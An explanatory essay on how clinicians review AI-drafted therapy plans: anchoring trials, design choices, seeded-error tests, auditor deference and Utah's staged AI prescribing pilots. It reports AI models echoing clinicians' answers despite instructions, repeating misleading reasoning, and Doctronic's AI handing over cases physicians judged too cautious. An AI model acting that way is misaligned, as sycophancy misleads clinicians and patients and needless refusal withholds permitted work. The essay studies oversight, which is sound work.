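Professional guidance comes closer to describing a good review. In September 2026, a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, published its recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026). The work group advises psychologists to reason independently before consulting AI "whenever feasible", verify what it produces, protect confidentiality, and review AI-assisted documentation before it enters the record.

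The first recommendation, that psychologists form a judgment before AI can influence it, fills a gap in the state laws. Cooper and colleagues argue that verification has a limit, because a psychologist who can't name what is missing won't notice an omission. They cite the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan as evidence that awareness of the problem is not a sufficient safeguard. They also advise psychologists to analyze AI text critically rather than lightly edit it, which is a higher standard than reading Ms. R.'s plan through and changing one word.

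The work group's report is neither association policy nor a practice guideline. Cooper and colleagues note that the American Psychological Association has no formal guidelines on AI, only a brief advisory and a 2025 guidance document. They report that, under the 2025 guidance, a sophisticated tool does not reduce the need for human oversight, and that the association's ethics code, which predates these tools, makes the professional accountable for the final decision.

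Such guidance could still matter in court, where an expert witness might cite it to show what a careful psychologist does. It could also influence what clinics buy. Cooper and colleagues recommend evaluating a tool before using it routinely, since declining a tool is easier than removing it later. They also suggest that practices adopt a written policy on AI use.

Reasoning first, as advised, takes some of the time that AI drafting is supposed to save, and the qualifier "whenever feasible" makes it easy for a busy clinician to skip. But it need not take long. Before opening the draft, Ms. R.'s therapist could write one line: "Low mood for two months, but ask about the good patches."

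## Which ways of presenting AI output keep judgment independent?

If Ms. R.'s therapist writes that line before opening the draft, she has a view of her own to compare with the AI's. Her clinic could also change how the software words its advice, what evidence it displays, whether it displays uncertainty, and how much she must do before she can sign. Researchers have tested versions of all these designs, though rarely with mental health clinicians. Independence and accuracy can conflict, because a design that helps a therapist resist bad advice may also lead her to reject good advice. A useful test has to measure both effects.

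### Who goes first

The best comparison of answering before and after reading AI advice gives only limited support for having clinicians answer first. The reason for that order is that clinicians can't anchor on advice they haven't read.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. One group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. The other group gave the system the case at the start and read its analysis before answering.

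Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they judged before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

| | Physician first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (cases) | 43 (146) | 27 (108) |
| Overall score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| AI's list included all the clinician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
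| AI's list included all the clinician's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, and that difference was significant.

One likely reason is that the AI did better than the physicians on these cases, so its influence helped them. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects clinicians better when the AI is wrong. Judging first does leave a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's analysis. In the group that judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians read the analysis and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since no group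 reconsidered its answers without AI.

The last two rows of the table show a reverse form of anchoring, in which the AI's analysis follows the clinician's. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group. When the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, 14 of its 29 supposedly independent lists contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze the case before considering those answers. When it received only the case, just one of its 29 lists contained all three diagnoses given by a physician in the other group.

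Such agreement makes a second opinion less useful. Suppose a therapist misses an important fact in 30 of 100 cases and the AI misses it in 40. If their misses are independent, the share of cases in which both miss it is:

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

That is 12 cases. If the AI repeats the therapist's view, both miss the fact in all 30 cases she misses. The true figure would probably fall between 12 and 30, because some cases are difficult for both therapists and AI.

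In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. When the models first received a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, their own lists included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's assessment before sharing their own.

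A clinic could avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the therapist write down her view first and keeping it from the AI until the AI has finished its draft. Neither group in Everett and colleagues' trial worked this way.

Making a decision before seeing AI advice may also make clinicians stubborn. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment with dermatologists who could revise their decisions after seeing AI advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The figures don't show whether they would have accepted more of the correct advice if they had seen it before deciding.

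AI output can also make clinicians more certain without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. No group reread the images without AI, so rereading alone could have had the same effect.

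Other physicians have revised their work more successfully. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations for 200 scenarios. Their revisions raised the quality tier of their plans in 51 scenarios and lowered it in six. They mostly added tests, treatments and referrals they had left out.

### Instructions and descriptions

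A hurried reader can simply carry out an instruction, while a description leaves her to decide what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this difference using mental health emergencies. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, along with 516 people without clinical expertise.

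Each participant read eight fictional summaries of crisis hotline calls, each about a man in distress, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Others received advice from an unbiased model or no advice.

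The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. A value of 1 means no difference, and a higher value means greater odds of calling the police.

| Comparison | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white men, biased AI | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned, biased AI | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Biased AI suggested the police, compared with when it did not | 2.82 | 0.87 |
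| Unbiased AI suggested the police, compared with when it did not | 2.74 | 1.57 |

Clinicians who worked without AI showed no significant bias. Those given biased instructions by the AI called the police significantly more often for Black and Muslim men, but those given biased descriptions did not. People without clinical expertise showed the same pattern.

A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that wording clearly changed how much clinicians followed the biased AI, and probably changed how they treated Muslim men. The difference for Black men (1.54 versus 1.12) could be due to chance. Descriptions also seem to have weakened the influence of the unbiased AI, so a clinic using them might benefit less from good advice.

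*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on any general rule against direct recommendations. The trial gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible choice.

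Physicians made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions with the single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid, compared with 47.1% without AI. The single recommendation was significantly better than the list of options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from working without AI.

The AI's recommendations were often poor. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have made an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Many instead used it as a starting point, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but adjusting the drugs that raise blood pressure. Lists of options to avoid sometimes steered physicians away from good treatments, and receiving several conflicting suggestions frustrated some physicians.

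The two experiments may have had different results because they involved different decisions. Participants in the hotline study could only send medical help or call the police, so they could not improve a bad instruction by adjusting it. A treatment plan is more like sepsis care, because a therapist can keep the sleep diary and question the antidepressant. But she can adapt a recommendation only if she notices what is wrong with it, and the sepsis physicians had a detailed account of the patient to consult.

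Clinicians don't always want advice without a recommendation. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, one participant said a label of medium risk would prompt the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" Participants also worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially if it stayed in the patient's record. A therapist who rejects part of a drafted plan may have the same worry.

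### Evidence without a verdict

Explanations that accompany an AI's conclusion have often failed to help clinicians catch errors. Software could instead show the evidence and leave the conclusion to the clinician. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one such approach, called Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. The paper also cites a study of question answering in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources.

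For Ms. R., the software could set out evidence for and against both major depression and bipolar II disorder. Her therapist would then have to consider bipolar II even if she hadn't thought of it herself. But the therapist would have more to read, and the software would have to include the right alternatives.

Highlighting is a simpler approach. The underlining in the autism software that Leroy and colleagues tested could direct a clinician back to the child's record. A slider adjusts how strict the matching is, so she can see whether the suggested diagnosis depends on a few borderline sentences. The study doesn't show the effect of highlighting alone, because participants also saw the suggested diagnosis. Researchers could test that effect by hiding the suggestion from half the participants.

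Information can influence a decision even without a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), the clinicians who learned that most of their colleagues had not given a particular patient a blood pressure drug all gave fluids instead. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that descriptive systems aren't neutral, because they can favor certain values and goals. Software that highlighted only Ms. R.'s low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest would suggest depression without naming it.

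### Making the clinician do more work

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so the person has to think about it. Medicine used such methods before AI, including checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 members of the public recruited online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

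| Correctly identified the ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing its suggestion immediately:

(27 − 8) ÷ (49 − 8) ≈ 0.46

It did so without reducing accuracy across all the meals. But the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

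Participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved results on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only among people who enjoy mental effort. Choosing ingredients also differs greatly from planning therapy, and a therapist who reviews drafts every day might learn to click through the extra steps. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

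Some companies, including Talkspace, require clinicians to edit a draft before signing it. Roca and colleagues recommend that clinicians actively confirm or edit content with clinical consequences, but they did not test this design proposal. Changing a single word apparently satisfies Talkspace's rule, so a rule like this may not make a therapist reconsider the plan. A question about what evidence would change the diagnosis would be harder to answer without thinking about Ms. R., although the therapist could still paste in a stock reply.

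### Showing when the AI is unsure

Showing the AI's uncertainty could help a clinician decide which parts of a draft to check, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It lists confidence signals among the features that influenced this match, along with several others, including the quality of explanations and feedback on the system's performance, so it can't show how much the confidence signals helped.

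*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI assistance only when the clinician is unsure. That would depend on clinicians knowing when they need help, and in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians' confidence barely changed when bad advice made their choices worse.

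A confidence score would also do little about omissions, because it covers only what the draft includes.

Telling the AI about their own doubts may be more useful for clinicians. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5 included the right diagnosis less often when a clinician gave it misleading reasoning (65.1%, down from 75.5%). Adding that the clinician was not confident in that reasoning reversed the drop, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

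### AI as a critic

AI can check a plan that the clinician has written instead of writing one itself. The clinician still forms her own view, and the software comments only when it finds a possible problem. This design has had the largest test in real clinics.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. About half the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check their entries as they moved from one part of the record to the next. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. Clinicians had to read and acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they could still reject the advice.

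Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. History-taking errors fell by 32%, which is especially relevant to Ms. R., whose therapist forgot to ask a follow-up question. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings, as the share of visits that initially triggered a red one fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

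The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the reviewers worked from the written records, better documentation may explain some of the reduction in errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

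Early versions of the tool produced too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, and clinicians begin to ignore warnings that appear too often. Penda considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back.

A critic that reads only the therapist's note would miss anything she left out. To find those omissions, it would also need the session transcript, which would make the check more useful but require the clinic to keep a sensitive recording or transcript for longer.

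### A review workflow for Ms. R.

A clinic could combine the better-supported features into four steps:

| Step | What happens | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided formulation | The therapist writes a few lines before opening the draft | Tested with physicians, whose scores improved after they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis. Its advantage over AI-first is inferred |
| 2. Separate AI draft | The AI works from the full transcript and doesn't receive her formulation | Tests show that AI output is more independent this way. The benefit for treatment plans is inferred |
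| 3. List of disagreements | The software compares the two and links each difference to the transcript | Everett and colleagues tested a comparison as part of a larger system. The links are inferred |
| 4. Decision with the patient | The therapist discusses the open questions and goals with Ms. R. | Inferred |

No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence, in therapy or elsewhere.

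Ms. R.'s therapist might begin with: "Two months of low mood and withdrawal from friends. Good patches with very little sleep. Find out what these are before settling the diagnosis." This takes her two minutes. She only has to record what she thinks is going on and what she doesn't yet know, not write a full plan.

The software then lists the differences. The therapist mentions good patches that the draft leaves out, and the list links to the remark about them forty minutes into the session. The draft gives major depression as the diagnosis, while she has left the diagnosis open, and it includes an antidepressant referral that she didn't mention. The list doesn't recommend either version. She should see it before she discusses the plan with Ms. R., for the same reason that Penda's clinicians needed their warnings early.

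The therapist calls Ms. R. before sending the referral and asks about the good patches. If Ms. R. says her sister finds her alarming during them, the therapist can arrange an assessment for bipolar disorder and describe the good patches in the referral. If they happen only when Ms. R. stays up on energy drinks to meet a deadline, depression may still be the best diagnosis. She and Ms. R. can also discuss the treatment goals, since Ms. R. may care more about seeing her friends again than about a PHQ-9 score below 10.

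If the writing and comparison take five minutes per draft, 25 drafts a week would take just over two hours, which would use up the two hours that the median psychologist in the National Register survey reported saving with AI. A clinic could reserve the full process for first plans and major revisions. For three of those a week, the extra work would take 15 minutes, plus any calls to patients.

The workflow is weakest when the therapist has forgotten the good patches too, because her formulation and the draft would agree on depression and the list of disagreements could be empty. The clinic could guard against this by having the AI search the transcript for anything that doesn't fit the proposed diagnosis. AI reviewers are poor at noticing what a note leaves out, but here the AI would be looking for something that is in the transcript. It might find Ms. R.'s remark about sleeping three hours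 a night, although its accuracy on therapy transcripts would need testing first.

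## How can a clinic tell whether its review is working?

Suppose Ms. R.'s clinic adopts this workflow. Three months later, its software shows that therapists signed 95% of AI-drafted plans without changing anything important. The figure could be that high because the drafts are good or because the therapists have stopped reading them.

### Why approval and edit rates mislead

The approval rate depends on the quality of the drafts as well as the quality of the review:

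approval rate = (share of drafts that are right × share of right drafts kept) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong drafts missed)

Two clinics can therefore have the same approval rate for very different reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are right | 95% | 80% |
| Right drafts kept | 100% | 98% |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 100% | 17% |
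| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong drafts signed anyway, as a share of all drafts | 0% | 17% |

Edit rates have the same problem, as Talkspace's 93% similarity showed. Low similarity would be just as hard to interpret, since a therapist can rewrite every sentence and keep the wrong diagnosis. If the clinic sets a target for edits, therapists will probably make more of them without necessarily improving the plans.

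### What to measure instead

The clinic needs to know what share of wrong drafts its therapists correct and what share of right drafts they keep. It needs both figures because a therapist who rejects everything the AI writes would correct every wrong draft but also discard every right one.

Both measures require someone to know which drafts are wrong. For practice cases, the clinic can decide this in advance. For real patients, it can use a blind second formulation. Another clinician listens to the recorded session and writes a short formulation without seeing the AI draft or the signed plan. This clinician has to work from the recording, because a summary that omitted Ms. R.'s good patches would mislead both clinicians in the same way.

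Competent clinicians often disagree, so the clinic also needs a baseline rate of agreement. Suppose two of its clinicians, both working without AI, reach the same main diagnosis in 75 of 100 intakes. If AI-assisted plans match the blind formulation in 74 of 100, the clinic has little evidence that the drafts are making diagnoses worse. If they match in only 60, the drafts may be leading therapists to diagnoses they would not have reached alone. But the AI could be correcting mistakes that both clinicians would have made, so a third clinician should judge the disagreements without knowing who wrote which version.

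The DSM-5 field trials used much the same method to measure how reliable diagnoses are, so it is well established for that purpose, but monitoring AI-assisted plans would extend it to a different one. It also takes an hour and a half per case. At that rate, 100 blind formulations would take 150 hours, and most clinics could manage only a few each month.

### When auditors see the AI's ratings

Many organizations already employ people to audit clinical notes, and may give these auditors AI help too. Headway, a company whose network of 80,000 mental health providers handles more than a million visits a month, gave its auditors AI help in 2025. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this changed their decisions.

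The ten auditors were licensed therapists with at least three years in practice. To qualify, each had to match expert ratings on at least 90% of items in a set of training notes. They read intake notes and marked 13 items as pass or fail, including trauma history, suicidal thoughts, whether the symptoms fit the diagnosis and whether the treatment plan was evidence-based.

From April to July 2025 the auditors rated 9,711 notes without AI. In August and September they rated 2,677 notes with help from Claude Sonnet 4, which extracted relevant passages for each item, recommended a pass or fail and gave a brief reason. The auditors saw all this before making their own decisions.

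The average pass rate rose by about 2%, and the average review time fell by 8%, from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. Individual changes in pass rates ranged from −35% to +35%, but a manager who looked only at the averages would conclude that the auditors were working slightly faster and judging much as before. McLeod and colleagues describe the individual changes as changes by auditor, but they also found that no single auditor shifted to an extreme, so the range probably refers to each auditor's change on each item.

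The pass rate on the treatment-plan item fell substantially, and auditors agreed with the AI almost every time. Pass rates rose on trauma history, self-harm and harm to others, and agreement was also high on those items. On items where auditors agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, pass rates barely changed.

If auditors' pass rate shifts sharply after the AI arrives and they then agree with it almost always, the AI has probably influenced them. Suppose they passed 80% of treatment plans before it arrived and 50% afterward, and agreed with it on 98% of the later plans. The AI must have passed between 48% and 52% of those plans. If it would have passed a similar share of the earlier ones, the auditors would have disagreed with it on at least 28% of them, compared with 2% afterward.

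The study can't show whether the auditors' decisions got better or worse, because nobody independently established the right ratings. Trauma history can appear in several places in a note, so the AI may have found passages the auditors had been missing. The auditors may also have deferred to it. The notes could have changed between spring and late summer, and the auditors knew the tool was new, which may have affected how closely they checked it. Headway staff co-wrote the study. Headway could learn more by running the same model on the 9,711 earlier notes, which would show how often the auditors agreed with the AI before they could see its ratings.

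An auditor who sees the AI's rating before deciding is no longer an independent check on it. If a company uses the auditors' ratings to measure the AI's accuracy, the AI will look accurate partly because the auditors followed it. McLeod and colleagues suggest delaying the display of AI ratings, having blinded reviewers settle disagreements, and periodically rechecking items with high agreement but large shifts in pass rates. A clinic could easily neglect those items because high agreement looks reassuring.

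Even independent auditors would probably pass Ms. R.'s plan if they read only her note, because its parts all fit together.

### AI that scores the session

Software can instead score the session itself. Supervisors rarely have time to do this, because reviewing a session often takes longer than the session. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, tested three language models that a clinic could run on its own computers. The models read transcripts of cognitive behavioral therapy for people with serious mental illness, such as schizophrenia, and scored 60 items on how well the therapist followed the treatment.

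Experts rated 30 of the sessions. Two experts both rated ten of these and agreed well (kappa 0.71). The model the researchers chose agreed with the experts only moderately (kappa 0.46). It may do worse on new sessions, because the researchers used those same 30 to choose the model and its settings.

The scores did reflect real differences between treatments. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some patients cognitive behavioral therapy and others supportive contact. The model scored the cognitive behavioral sessions significantly higher on four of five skills. A clinic could use such scores to look for notes that describe "cognitive restructuring" in sessions where the therapist mostly listened.

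The model also wrote suggestions for the therapists, which three experts rated 4.62 out of 5 for how easily a therapist could act on them. But when the experts compared pairs of suggestions, they hardly agreed on which was better, and the study did not test whether therapists improved after reading them. Pillai and colleagues want people to review all the output and oppose using it for autonomous decisions about a clinician's competence or employment. The output would also be a poor test of a treatment plan, because a therapist can deliver cognitive behavioral therapy very well to someone who needs a different treatment.

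### When two models make the same mistake

A clinic might use one model to draft plans and another to check them. Suppose the drafting model omits a crucial fact from 10 of 100 plans, and the checking model misses 30% of omissions. The checking model would miss about three of the ten omissions if the two models' failures are independent, but it could miss all ten if both models tend to overlook the same facts.

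Buying the second model from a different company may help, but it doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In the eating disorder study, some pairs of models agreed much more closely than others. The clinic can test its own pair by giving both models the same practice sessions. Suppose one model misses 20% of the important facts and the other misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same fact about 6% of the time (0.20 × 0.30). A much higher rate would mean they tend to miss the same facts.

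The checking model also needs the session transcript to have any chance of finding Ms. R.'s good patches.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the clinic places in a test draft to see whether reviewers catch it. The clinic should seed errors in practice cases, not live records. If a therapist missed one in a real plan, the patient could receive the wrong treatment, and the clinic would have deliberately put a false statement in a medical record.

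For a realistic test, the therapist could interview an actor playing a patient and review an AI draft later the same day. Some drafts would contain a serious error and others none, and she would not know how many to expect. The clinic would count an error as caught only if she corrected it, not if she only changed the wording around it. It should take the errors from drafts its own software produced, with patients' details altered, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

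If reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. The clinic would know that its reviewers miss many errors, but the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%. The interval should be somewhat wider if a few therapists did most of the reviewing, since one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses.

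The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 60 errors included 20 of each kind:

| Seeded error | Caught | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Unsuitable goal or intervention | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Omission | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

This clinic should worry most about omissions. It could require therapists to write down their own view first, as in the workflow above, then test them again. But a small test can detect only large improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of errors caught, the clinic would need about 290 seeded errors in each round.

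A clinic can also measure how often reviewers avoid making error-free drafts worse. If they make harmful changes to nine of 60 such drafts, they have avoided harming 85% of them. Rewarding therapists only for catching errors could lower that percentage.

To estimate how many bad plans reach patients, the clinic also has to check a sample of real drafts against recordings. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, about 1.5% of signed plans will contain one (0.05 × 0.30). The true figure could be higher, because therapists probably read more carefully when they know they are taking a test.

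Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well physicians review AI-drafted patient messages and how medical students respond to faulty drug alerts, so there is a good basis for using the method to measure review. It is a further assumption that regular testing would improve therapists' everyday reviews.

### Watching how patients do

Regular symptom questionnaires have the strongest evidence of any measure here, but most of it is for detecting when patients are getting worse, rather than for evaluating a clinic's review. They do this much better than therapists do, and randomized trials have generally found small benefits when therapists receive warnings about these patients.

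Average outcomes are much less useful for judging the review of AI drafts. Suppose bad drafts lead to the wrong plan for 2% of patients, and each of them improves by 8 fewer points on the PHQ-9. The clinic's average improvement would fall by only 0.16 points. If patients' scores typically vary by about 6 points, that is a difference of 0.027 standard deviations, and the rule of thumb given earlier puts the number of patients needed to detect it at:

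16 ÷ 0.027² ≈ 22,000 per group

No ordinary clinic has that many patients, so stable averages are little reassurance. Questionnaires would be more useful for identifying individual patients who aren't improving as expected. A therapist could then write a new formulation for each of them without opening the old draft. This might not help Ms. R., whose PHQ-9 score could look excellent during a good period. A questionnaire about past periods of high mood would be more likely to reveal the error, although a positive answer would still need to be followed by an interview.

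### Work without AI, and time to review

The clinic could also have therapists handle some cases without AI, such as one new intake in ten. This would give therapists practice and provide the baseline for blind formulations. The software should assign these cases at random. If therapists chose them, they might keep the AI for difficult patients, which would make unaided work look better than it is.

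The evidence for scheduled work without AI is indirect. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on some days, so occasional practice may not preserve a skill. The colonoscopy studies don't show how often a therapist would need to practice without AI.

Reviewing drafts also takes time, and clinicians won't have that time if the clinic fills every hour saved with more appointments. Headway's auditors needed about eight minutes to check a note, without listening to the session. At that pace, a therapist with 25 drafts a week would spend more than three hours reviewing them.

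The evidence for caseload limits is weaker than this arithmetic might suggest. The medical students described earlier made about as many errors with interruptions as without, and a therapist with plenty of time can still defer to a draft. The clinic could log how long each plan stays open, but only very short times would be informative. A sensible policy would be to hold caseloads steady when AI drafting begins and raise them only if therapists still do well on seeded-error tests.

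### Staged release in Utah

A clinic can start by using AI drafts for only some patients. Utah's prescribing pilots are an example of staged release, in which people check every decision at first and fewer as the system proves reliable. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can together temporarily waive a state rule so that a company can test an AI product.

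One of the pilots is for psychiatric drugs. Legion Health's AI may renew existing prescriptions for drugs such as common antidepressants, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The AI must hand a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The pilot had not started by December 2, 2026, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company planned to launch it by the end of the year.

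The other pilots in this table cover general medicine and acne. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the review stages for Doctronic, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes those for Nolla Health.

| Company | What the AI may do | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 |
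| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs at the same dose | First 250 requests | Next 1,000, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health | Start or refill acne treatments applied to the skin | First 100 patients | Daily for a stage of 500 patients, then weekly samples |

To advance, Legion's AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. These thresholds are demanding, but an agreement rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. If clinicians see the AI's recommendation before they decide, some of their agreement could be deference. The test would be better if clinicians first decided from the patient's information alone.

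Even with perfect review, 250 cases are too few to rule out rare harm. If none of them contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). For a drug that thousands of people take, that rate could mean dozens of serious errors.

Doctronic's pilot has been running since January 2026. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and 69% of its decisions to hand a case to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered the other 31% of handovers too cautious. Reporting the two rates separately helps because a system can look safe by handing over anything difficult.

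Doctronic has since cited 97% agreement. But Nonalgorithmic, citing an October report from the public radio station KUER, writes that reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. An agreement rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. To address this, Utah had Doctronic grade each disagreement by risk during early monitoring. About three months into the pilot, none was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. However, these were the company's own grades, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients. The pilots also can't show that staged release prevents harm, because they don't compare it with any other approach.

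The handover rules also depend on the information the AI has. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers on Doctronic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Legion's rule about mania would protect someone like Ms. R. only if she brought up her good patches herself or the system asked about them in words she recognized.

A clinic could still copy some of Utah's rules. A company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also changed Doctronic's agreement to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total. A clinic could similarly test initial treatment plans separately from routine progress notes, because good results on easy documents are weak evidence of good results on hard ones.

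The clinic could start by having therapists write their own plans while the AI drafts others that nobody uses for treatment. Comparing the two would reveal common errors before any could reach a patient. Therapists could then start editing AI drafts, writing blind formulations for many cases at first and for a small sample later. The clinic should decide in advance who can halt the process. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but officials declined.

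A clinic that passes every stage can't rely on that result permanently, because software changes. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. When a vendor replaces the model behind its drafts, the clinic's earlier test results apply to a product it no longer uses, so the clinic should repeat the seeded-error test and return to closer review until it has the new results.

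## What does this case show about human oversight of AI?

Many people besides therapists have to approve what AI produces. Programmers review AI-written code, judges receive algorithmic risk scores, and users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) click to allow or refuse individual actions. In each case, someone has decided the system is acceptable because a person checks it. Policymakers call this human oversight, or keeping a human in the loop. Mental health care is a useful test of the idea because the reviewer is a trained professional who knows the patient and is responsible for the plan.

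### What a reviewer needs

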